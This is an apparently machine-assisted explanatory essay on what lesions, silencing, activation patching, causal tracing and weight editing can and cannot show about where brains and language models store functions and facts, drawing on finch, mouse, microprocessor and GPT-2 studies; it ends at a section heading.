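An adult male zebra finch has one courtship song, which he learned when young and repeats with little variation. A brain region called HVC is essential for the song and seems to generate its timing. HVC receives input from a smaller region called Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five finches. When the birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. In five other finches, they injected Nif with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were shapeless and variable, like the first attempts of young birds or the songs of adults that have lost HVC.

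The same thing happened in rats. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water, and each had developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this 5 to 10 days after losing the motor cortex, an area involved in controlling movement. But when Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, the drug disrupted both the timing and the movements, although it acted on far less tissue than the lesions had removed. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterward it performed as well as ever.

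Researchers usually explain such differences by saying that an animal with a lesion has time to relearn the task using other parts of its brain. Otchy and colleagues chose skills that the animals could not practise by accident while recovering. The rats and finches regained their individual movements and songs without practice, so relearning was not the explanation.

The researchers proposed instead that silencing one area had disrupted another. Nif excites HVC, so silencing Nif suddenly removes some of HVC's usual input, and HVC can no longer produce its own pattern of activity. Over the following hours and days, HVC neurons adjust their sensitivity until their activity returns to normal.

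To test this, the researchers had to record from HVC just after a lesion, when surgery normally keeps a bird from singing. They implanted electrodes beforehand and used a current to destroy Nif on one side of the brain while the birds were awake and moving freely. The current destroyed more than 80 per cent of the targeted Nif in four of eleven birds. Activity in HVC dropped immediately. The four birds sang again after little more than an hour on average, and some of their early songs were badly degraded. Their songs were reliably back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC by the third. HVC's activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif, which suggests that the lost input caused the change rather than the shock.

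A simulation showed that the explanation could work. The researchers modelled HVC as a chain of neurons in which each group sets off the next. Without input from Nif, activity travelled along the chain more slowly and often died out before the end, just as the finches' songs had slowed and broken off early in the first days after a lesion. The simulated activity recovered when the neurons could adjust. Otchy and colleagues accept that some other process might produce the same recovery. They could not run a similar test in rats because nobody had yet identified the circuits that control the lever presses.

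### What the silencing changed

Muscimol might have leaked from Nif into HVC and affected the song by a route that bypassed Nif, which would break the second of Woodward's four conditions on an intervention. Otchy and colleagues ruled this out by injecting the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, where it had no effect on the song. The experiment is therefore sound evidence that suddenly silencing Nif changes the song.

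However, people who silence a brain area usually want to know whether it supplies information that the behaviour requires, such as which syllable comes next. As a test of that, the silencing broke the second condition, because it removed both any information that Nif supplied and excitation that HVC needed to work. The loss of excitation could ruin the song even if Nif supplied no information. After a lesion, HVC could adjust to the missing excitation, but it presumably could not have recovered missing information without practice.

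Otchy and colleagues call an area instructive if it contributes essential information or computation to a behaviour, and permissive if the behaviour merely fails when the area suddenly stops working. They conclude that Nif is permissive for an adult's song. Nif is probably instructive for other behaviours, since young finches need it to learn their songs by imitation. To distinguish these roles, the researchers had to know that Nif excites HVC and that neurons can compensate for lost input, but not how HVC produces a song.

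Later work supports their conclusion about Nif. Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, destroyed Nif and two other forebrain regions that excite HVC, all in the same birds. The songs deteriorated briefly and then recovered, so these regions had not been compensating for one another.

Trusel and colleagues also re-examined Uva, a region of the thalamus that sends signals to HVC. Earlier researchers had found that electrically stimulating Uva stopped the song between syllables, which suggested that signals from Uva move the song from one syllable to the next. But an electric current also affects nearby cells and passing nerve fibres. When Trusel and colleagues used light to stimulate only the Uva neurons that connect to HVC, the song stopped in about 1 per cent of trials. When they stimulated the surrounding thalamus as well, the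 song stopped in 91 per cent of trials, and the birds blinked and stopped moving. The current in the earlier experiments had probably activated visual pathways near Uva and startled the birds. If so, the electrical stimulation failed the second condition in the ordinary way, by affecting the song through cells other than its target.

### When recovery is misleading

Recovery after a lesion does not prove that an area was merely permissive, because another area may have taken over its work. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, gives the example of rapid eye movements in monkeys. These soon recover if a monkey loses either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but losing both causes lasting problems. Lesions can also have side effects. When Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, removed the primary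 visual cortex of mice, many neurons died in a part of the thalamus that the researchers had not touched.

Quintana and colleagues developed a way to distinguish the possibilities without a lesion. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the visual cortex in three stages:

1. They silenced it briefly, on one trial in three. The mice did much worse on those trials.
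2. They silenced it throughout every session for six days. By the first full day, the mice could detect the patterns about as well as they had before with the cortex working.
3. They went back to silencing it on one trial in three. The mice did badly on those trials again.

If the visual cortex had been only permissive, the areas it excites should have adjusted during the second stage, and briefly silencing it should then have done little harm. The researchers conclude that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task but can switch to another route when it stays silent. The mice did not begin each new session of the second stage badly and then improve, even though the cortex worked normally between sessions. This is evidence against the possibility that the other areas had adjusted but lost the adjustment whenever the cortex was working again. The conclusion depends on assumptions about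 how quickly brains compensate, but not on any theory of how the visual cortex detects a pattern.

### Disabling every transistor

Conclusions about a brain are hard to check when nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari VCS, a home video game console, used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect, and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

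Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each transistor, which is a switch, by holding it permanently on. They then started each game and recorded whether the chip drew the first picture.

| Games that failed when the transistor was disabled | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
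| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 were *Donkey Kong* transistors and others *Space Invaders* transistors. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading".

More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the researchers already had a complete wiring diagram and a record of every transistor's activity. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last dot displayed on the screen, although they played no direct part in setting it.

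### Why "needed for *Donkey Kong*" explains so little

The claim that *Donkey Kong* needs a particular transistor is true. The simulation runs exactly the same way each time unless someone changes it, so if the game fails when one transistor is stuck on, that change caused the failure. Few experiments on living things alter a single part so precisely.

But the claim covers only one game's opening moments and one way of disabling a transistor. Holding the transistor permanently off might have given a different result, so "disabling" it is ambiguous. Jonas and Kording also think the results are unlikely to carry over to other games.

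The claim also does not describe what the transistor does. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then reads the next one. An instruction might add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuit that adds them is built from simpler circuits called logic gates, each made of a few transistors. None of these parts is specific to a game. Suppose that, of the three games, only *Donkey Kong* uses a certain instruction while loading. Disabling a transistor that helps decode the instruction would stop only that game, but the transistor would do the same job in any program that used the instruction.

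*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures play which roles, rather than data. Jonas and Kording partly agree, since they say they could have looked for adding circuits if they had known the chip contained any. But they also suggest better experiments.

### Better tasks and combined lesions

The chip must do many things to start a game, so a failure to start reveals little about which one went wrong. Jonas and Kording suggest making the chip repeat a single operation. If disabling a transistor stopped the chip from adding numbers but not from copying them, an experimenter could reasonably suspect that the transistor belonged to the adding circuit. They point out that neuroscientists can seldom do the equivalent, because behaviours that use only one function of the brain are very hard to find. Choosing addition as the task also assumes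 that the chip adds, which is a theory of what the chip does but not of how it does it.

Researchers could also disable several parts at once. Removing one part may have no effect if another takes over, as backup components in language models sometimes do. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to have no effect when disabled alone might have mattered in combination.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a network of 19 units that plays *Space Invaders* to see what combined lesions can add. The network averages 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. When they removed one connection at a time, removing one unit's connection to itself did the most damage. Yet removing that whole unit, with all 11 of its connections, did no harm.

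The unit's output makes the player do nothing. Another unit excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that inhibition, the unit dominates the others and the player stands still. Removing the exciting input as well restores the player's performance. Neuroscientists call this kind of result the Sprague effect. They first observed it in cats, where a second brain lesion can partly reverse the harm done by the first.

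Fakhar and Hilgetag measured each part's contribution with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. If every part is removed and the parts are then put back one at a time, a part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part goes back, taken over all possible orders. With invented numbers, the network might score 100 when the input is present without the brake, and 300 in every other case. Putting the brake back before the input changes nothing, and putting it back afterwards adds 200, so its value is +100. Putting the input back first subtracts 200, and putting it back second changes nothing, so its value is −100. Removing only the input from the intact network would leave the score at 300, so the input would seem irrelevant.

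The real network gave the same pattern, with a large positive value for the brake and a negative one for the input. But as Fakhar and Hilgetag point out, a Shapley value does not show what a part computes. They found the brake by examining the wiring and activity around the parts with extreme values. The method also becomes impractical for large systems. The 6502 has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors, and the number of possible combinations of transistors has more than a thousand digits. Even for 19 units, the researchers had to estimate the values from a sample of orders.

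### How far a chip resembles a brain

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is very different from a brain. A small team designed the 6502, whereas brains evolved. A neuron typically has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor, and brains can reorganise themselves after damage. Jonas and Kording argue that several differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small, contains only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time.

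The chip is, however, a harder test for lesion experiments than many brain areas, because the 6502 is a general-purpose machine. The program in its memory determines whether it plays *Donkey Kong* or *Pitfall*, so no part of the chip could be specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Finches have circuits dedicated to song, so learning that a finch cannot sing its song without HVC is more informative than learning that a game needs a certain transistor. It still leaves open whether HVC generates the song or merely relays it.

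Trusel and colleagues also stimulated HVC with a brief flash of light. The finch stopped singing in about 87 per cent of trials and usually started again from the beginning, whichever syllable it had reached. When they stimulated RA, a region that receives HVC's output, the song stopped just as reliably, but the bird was less likely to restart it and took longer to do so. They infer that HVC generates the sequence and RA passes on the commands. UT Southwestern (2026), the university where most of the team works, compares the sequence to a row of dominoes that all fall once the first is tipped.

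This supports the interventionist reply to the microprocessor study, which is that no interventionist claimed that a single fact about what makes a difference explains a whole system. For Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome would change under a range of interventions. The list of essential transistors covers one kind of change to each transistor and one crude outcome, while an account of the adding circuit predicts the result for any two numbers and any fault in the circuit.

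*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a stricter standard. To understand a circuit, one must be able to work out, from a compact description, the smallest set of interventions that would make it behave in some desired way. Requiring a compact description rules out storing a simulation of the whole circuit and trying every intervention. Jonas and Kording's list would let someone stop *Donkey Kong* from loading, but not make the chip subtract when a program tells it to add.

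### Whether a part belongs to a mechanism

Mechanists have their own test of whether a part matters, and it also relies on interventions. Carl Craver's mutual manipulability test asks whether a part's activity belongs to the mechanism for the behaviour of a whole system. It does if three conditions hold:

1. The part and its activity are contained in the system and its behaviour.
2. Some intervention on the part's activity would change the system's behaviour.
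3. Some intervention on the system's behaviour would change the part's activity.

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, illustrate the test with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The leaves fold because certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. A chemical that blocks the release should affect the folding, and touching the plant triggers the release, so the release is part of the mechanism. A lesion experiment provides only the first kind of evidence, that interfering with a part affects the behavior of the whole.

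Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nothing can meet the third condition if "intervention" is used in Woodward's sense. The folding of the leaves consists of what the cells do, so it cannot change unless something in the cells changes too. An intervention on the folding should affect the ions only through the folding. But a touch releases the ions as an early stage of the folding, not by folding the leaves first. Philosophers call an intervention like this fat-handed, because it changes more than its target. If it does not count as an intervention, no part belongs to any mechanism. If it does, the folding causes the release of the ions, and most mechanists deny that a whole causes the activities of its parts.

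*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* replies that the argument must be wrong somewhere, since scientists perform such experiments all the time. But performing the experiments does not show that they satisfy Woodward's definition. Baumgartner and Gebharter, who do not object to the experiments either, propose treating the fat-handedness as evidence. If nobody can find a way to change the folding without also changing the cells, the best explanation is that the cells' activity is part of the folding. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* points out that this evidence is indirect, because an intervention that changes two things at once may be a common cause of both.

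Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, avoid the problem by revising the test. Experimenters start the behaviour in the usual way and see whether the part responds, then change the part and see whether the behaviour's outcome changes. Together, these experiments show that the part lies on a causal path from the start of the behaviour to its end. In the mimosa, for example, touch triggers the release of ions, which makes the leaf fold. Each experiment is an ordinary intervention on an earlier event to see its effect on a later one, so nobody has to intervene on the whole.

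Under the revised test, a transistor would count as part of the mechanism for *Donkey Kong* if it switches when the game starts and the game fails when the transistor is stuck on. Many of the 1,560 transistors that all three games need would probably pass for both *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall*. To find out what one of these transistors does, an engineer would still have to trace which gate it belongs to and where that gate sends its output.

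## Where language models store facts

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must hold that information somewhere in its weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used interventions to trace such facts to a model's middle layers, then changed the facts by editing those layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. Later experiments suggest that the place where a model carries a fact while answering need not be the best place to change it, in which case the two results do not conflict.

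### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model from 2019. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, by adding two contributions to the state from the layer before:

new state = old state + attention + MLP.

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time.

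Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that compares three runs on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the prompt as written, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but reset one hidden state to its value from the clean run, then let the model compute the rest.

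The indirect effect of a state is the amount of probability that returns when the researchers restore it:

indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, state restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.4.

Across 1,000 factual statements, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

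Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention contributions separately, over several neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They also restored a state while holding the MLPs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which must therefore have depended on the MLPs above them. The researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

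The tracing shows that, on these prompts, the restored state carries enough information to recover much of the correct answer. It does not show that the information came from that layer's weights, because a hidden state accumulates contributions from every earlier layer. The test with the MLPs held fixed narrows down the source, but only to a range of layers. The noise may also push activations outside their normal range.

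### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To test their proposal about storage, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the weights of a single MLP. They treat one of its matrices, W, as a memory that takes a key k and returns a value v, so that Wk = v. The key for the Space Needle, k\*, is the pattern of activations inside the MLP when the model reaches the end of that name, averaged over several contexts. They then search for a value, v\*, that would make the model answer "Paris", and replace W with

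W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the edited MLP returns the new value for the Space Needle. Including C keeps the disturbance to other stored values as small as possible.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one almost every time, and on 96 per cent of reworded prompts. It did little damage to the model's answers about similar subjects. For example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

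Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and edits at layer 18, close to the peak that tracing had found, carried over best to reworded prompts. They took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

### Whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked the relation one fact at a time, using 652 facts that a larger model, GPT-J, completed correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor, MEMIT, normally edit, yet the edits still worked.

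Each edit's score was the rise in the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the score of its edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent of the variation in scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8 per cent.

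These figures need some care because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer the researchers tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because edits to the last layer did worse. But the researchers found the same lack of relation with other measures of success, another model and another set of facts. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the correct answer from a noisy prompt. Even in this last task, the one most like tracing, tracing explained only about 3 per cent of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

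Hase and colleagues think causal tracing tests where hidden states carry a fact during a run, whereas editing tests where changing the weights will change the model's answer, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Because each layer adds to a running total, an edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, but Hase and colleagues also edited facts successfully at much earlier and later layers.

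This defence is persuasive, because the two experiments change different variables. Tracing changes an activation in one run, while ROME changes weights that the model uses in every later run. A weak relation between their results therefore does not refute either. But if the two experiments test different things, ROME's success cannot confirm what the tracing found, and Meng and colleagues used it as confirmation.

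More recent work often treats the two questions separately. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) distinguishes causal involvement from "editable storage". Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the tracing on newer models, including some that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They again found large effects from early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with these, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

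*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, still calls causal methods such as tracing the "gold standard" for localisation. That is reasonable if localisation means finding activations that affect an answer, but less so if it means finding where the weights store a fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Space Needle's location to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL with one wording of the prompt and to layer 14 with another. Three wordings about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20. These few examples are not a systematic study, but the weights were the same each time, so the layer with the largest effect must depend partly on the prompt's wording.

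### Edits at random locations

Researchers often cite a successful edit as evidence that they have found the part of a model responsible for a behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests how strong that evidence is, using truthfulness instead of individual facts. It starts with an existing method that selects, from a model's 1,024 attention heads, the 16 whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed pattern to these heads' activations made the model more truthful. Doing the same at 16 random heads often made no noticeable difference, so the selected heads seemed special.

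Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit they could for each set of heads. At the selected heads, these edits worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but edits at random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and found five where editing that head alone was as effective. None of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

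A successful edit therefore shows that changing the model at that place can change the behaviour. Showing that the place is special requires comparing it with other places, using the best available edit at each. The experiment covered one behaviour in one model, and the original selection relied on correlations instead of causal tracing, so the experiment does not show that models store facts everywhere. But it is a clear counterexample to the general rule that a successful edit shows where a model stores something.

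There is also evidence that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original facts instead of overwriting them. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a mask that blocks certain weights in an edited model. They used only a small set of edits to train it, but it also recovered the original answers for facts outside that set. A single mask could hardly have done this if the edits had destroyed the original facts. The researchers think the edits change what the model attends to, which stops it from retrieving facts it still stores.

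An example from Benz and colleagues also suggests that an edited fact differs from an ordinary one. They converted the hidden states at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Before any edit, "South", from "South Africa", became the leading answer for Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 42. After they used ROME to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the leading answer by layer 24.

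### Swapping weights instead of activations

Patching an activation overwrites everything that earlier layers have contributed to it. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that this makes it impossible to tell whether a part of the model retrieves a fact or only passes it on. Their method changes the weights instead. They train a copy of the model on new facts. Then, while the original model processes a sentence, they swap in the copy's weights for certain tokens only, leaving the earlier computation intact.

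In Nief and colleagues' main experiments, the new facts were about invented films and the real actors who supposedly starred in them. The model had to complete a sentence about one actor with the name of a co-star. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most probable continuations. Using the trained weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer gave almost the full performance of the trained copy. Using them everywhere except those two positions gave almost no correct answers. In some models and sentences, one of the two positions was enough.

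The model can apparently add the new information when it processes the actor's name, much as Meng and colleagues proposed, or retrieve it just before answering. In Gemma and Llama 3, Nief and colleagues traced the late retrieval mainly to MLPs in the last layers and to the weights that pass on attention's output. In the earlier account, attention in the higher layers instead copies a fact that the middle layers have already recalled.

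Nief and colleagues tested both the chosen positions and everything else, so they have evidence about what is necessary as well as what is sufficient. Their results concern newly learned facts in four fairly small models, and late retrieval was much weaker in GPT-2 XL than in Gemma or Llama 3. Even so, the results show that a model may have more than one way of producing the same fact, in which case the fact has no single location.

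### Facts planted in known weights

Researchers usually cannot check a claim about where a model stores a fact, because they don't know the true location. Comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing in advance where a model would store certain facts. They trained models on the personal details of six groups of invented people. While a model was learning about one group, they allowed only a randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights to change, with different weights for each group. They then tried to make the model forget three of the groups.

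The researchers scored each method on whether it changed the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller of two models, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, and a simple method that used the true locations scored 0.915. Yet the existing method suppressed the addresses almost as well. When the researchers trained the models further on other people's details, some of the suppressed addresses came back, but fewest did with the method that used the true locations. For phone and driving licence numbers, the best existing method was equally good at preventing this recovery.

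Location may therefore matter more for permanently removing a fact than for changing an answer. Boglioni and colleagues did not trace the planted facts, so the experiment did not directly test causal tracing, although one of the existing methods relied on earlier tracing results. They also acknowledge that ordinary training may not confine facts to particular weights, in which case there would be no true location for a method to use.

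### What changing refusal can show

Similar problems arise when researchers look for the source of a behaviour, such as a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. A researcher may find that changing a hidden state changes how often the chatbot refuses, and then call that state the refusal mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that the experiment does not support so strong a claim.

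They explain the gap with Pearl's three levels of causal question. The first two are association and intervention, which he calls seeing and doing. The third is the counterfactual, which asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not generally answer questions at a higher one. For example, a trial may show that a drug raises the recovery rate without showing whether a particular patient would have recovered anyway.

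| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | One can predict refusals from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them changes refusal on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have produced a refusal in this case |

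Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 harmful prompts, but refuses 90 when a researcher replaces one of its hidden states with a state from a prompt it refused. The replacement caused the extra refusals, but it may have done so by making the model begin with an apology whatever the request. The model would then refuse harmless requests too, and the state might have little to do with how the model normally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

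Calling the state "the refusal mechanism" implies that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it. To test this, a researcher can remove the state from runs in which the model would refuse and see whether it complies. The word "the" also implies that no other part would do as well, and testing that requires searching for alternatives, as Wang and Veitch did for truthfulness. Even if the claim passed both tests, it might not hold for a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's training.

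In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. They judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so their estimate is not a count of false claims.

Joshi and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further controls. This seems too pessimistic when the claim is only about activations, since a researcher can rerun the prompt with one hidden state changed and see whether the model refuses. Claims about what the activations represent are much harder to verify. To test whether the model would have refused if it had classified the request as harmful, the researcher must also show which activation values amount to that classification.

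## Activation patching that works through the wrong pathway

Patching can change a network's answer as predicted even if the network never uses what it stores at the patched location. Researchers can therefore be wrong when they conclude, as they often do, that the network stores a feature there and uses it. They can also miss a part that the network does use, because removing it may have little effect if another part takes over.

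### An example with two numbers

Suppose one layer of a network computes two numbers. The first is +1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular, but no later layer uses this number. The second is always 0, and the network's output equals the second number. The output is therefore 0 for every sentence, and the network does not use the difference between singular and plural.

A researcher can patch along a direction, which is a weighted combination of the numbers, instead of patching one number at a time. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from a source s into a target t gives

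patched = t + (v·s − v·t) v,

where v·s means multiplying the matching entries of v and s and adding the products. Take v = (1, 1)/√2, with the plural activations (1, 0) as the source and the singular activations (−1, 0) as the target. Then v·s − v·t = 1/√2 + 1/√2 = √2, and

patched = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The output changes from 0 to 1. Patching from singular into plural gives (0, −1), so the output becomes −1. Someone who saw only these outputs would think the network stores singular and plural along v and uses them to compute its output.

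The patch works because v combines two directions, though patching along either one alone would not change the output. The activation's component along the first direction differs between the sentences but doesn't affect the output. The output depends on the component along the second direction, which never differs between them. Patching along v adds part of the difference in the first component to the second.

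If the claim is that the first number affects the output, this patch breaks the second of Woodward's four conditions, because it reaches the output by a route that bypasses the first number. It also breaks the fourth, because it changes another cause of the output. But it is a sound test of the narrower claim that moving the activations along v changes the output. The silenced brain areas in songbirds raised the same question of which variable a claim is about. Two more interventions show the error. Patching only the first number gives (1, 0), patching only the second leaves (−1, 0), and the output is 0 both times.

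### Names in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that this can happen in a real language model, and called it an interpretability illusion. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model predicts "Mary". Some attention heads, which are components of the attention layers, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use that signal to predict the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

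Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal in that MLP anyway, using distributed alignment search, a method that uses training to find the direction to patch. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers, which a matrix then reduces to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything that follows. The researchers call these directions disconnected. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of 100 per cent means no preference remained on average.

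| What they patched | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% (a rise) | 0% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Most of the first effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, as in the two-number example. The direction in the hidden state passed a similar test. The preference still fell by 127.5 per cent when the researchers removed the part of that direction that the later heads ignore.

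Patching the whole layer was just another intervention. To find the disconnected part, the researchers had to read the next matrix, which required knowing the wiring but not how the model chooses a name. Interpreting the results required more theory. As the researchers acknowledge, the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel, and patching along one direction might disturb only one of them. They think this unlikely, partly because exact cancellation should be rare and partly because they found equally effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

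Later work shows that partial cancellation, at least, is common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. But this happens between layers, not inside one, and GPT-2 was one of the two families without it. The random weights are therefore the better argument, since training cannot have put a signal into weights it did not set.

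Makelov and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had found little. They found that ROME's edits to layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resemble a patch along a single direction, and that the matching patch's effect depends almost entirely on its disconnected part. An edit could therefore open a normally inactive route through an MLP whether or not the MLP stores the fact.

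### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions will be common in MLPs but reject the word "illusion". They think the directions reflect how networks spread information over many units. They also object to Makelov et al.'s evidence.

One objection concerns the test of removing a direction's disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues illustrate their argument with a small network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the input to the output. But the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues removed that part and patched from an input of 5 into an input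 of 1. The output reached only 1.8, so the test seemed to reject a direction that does carry the input to the output.

That result depends on leaving the rest of the direction shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1 in their code, which makes the output 5, so the honest direction passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then also gives 5, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because the two directions trade places when the same three numbers are described in rotated coordinates.

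The experimental objections are stronger. Wu and colleagues count flipping 4.2 per cent of answers as finding nothing, because their own searches on another task succeed about 85 per cent of the time. They also point out that the measure of preference can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by half but the answer stays the same. In the experiment on facts, the search learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only insert the other fact's answer.

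The last objection does not apply to the experiment on names, which was tested on new names, places and sentence patterns. Makelov and colleagues also reply reasonably to the objection that few answers flipped. Several parts of a model often share a task, they argue, and three parts with this much influence would together change the answer. Still, this MLP would not have misled anyone who counted flipped answers. The experiment shows that a patch can have a substantial effect through a route the model does not normally use. It is weaker evidence that researchers often mistake such a route for the real one.

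### Activations that no input produces

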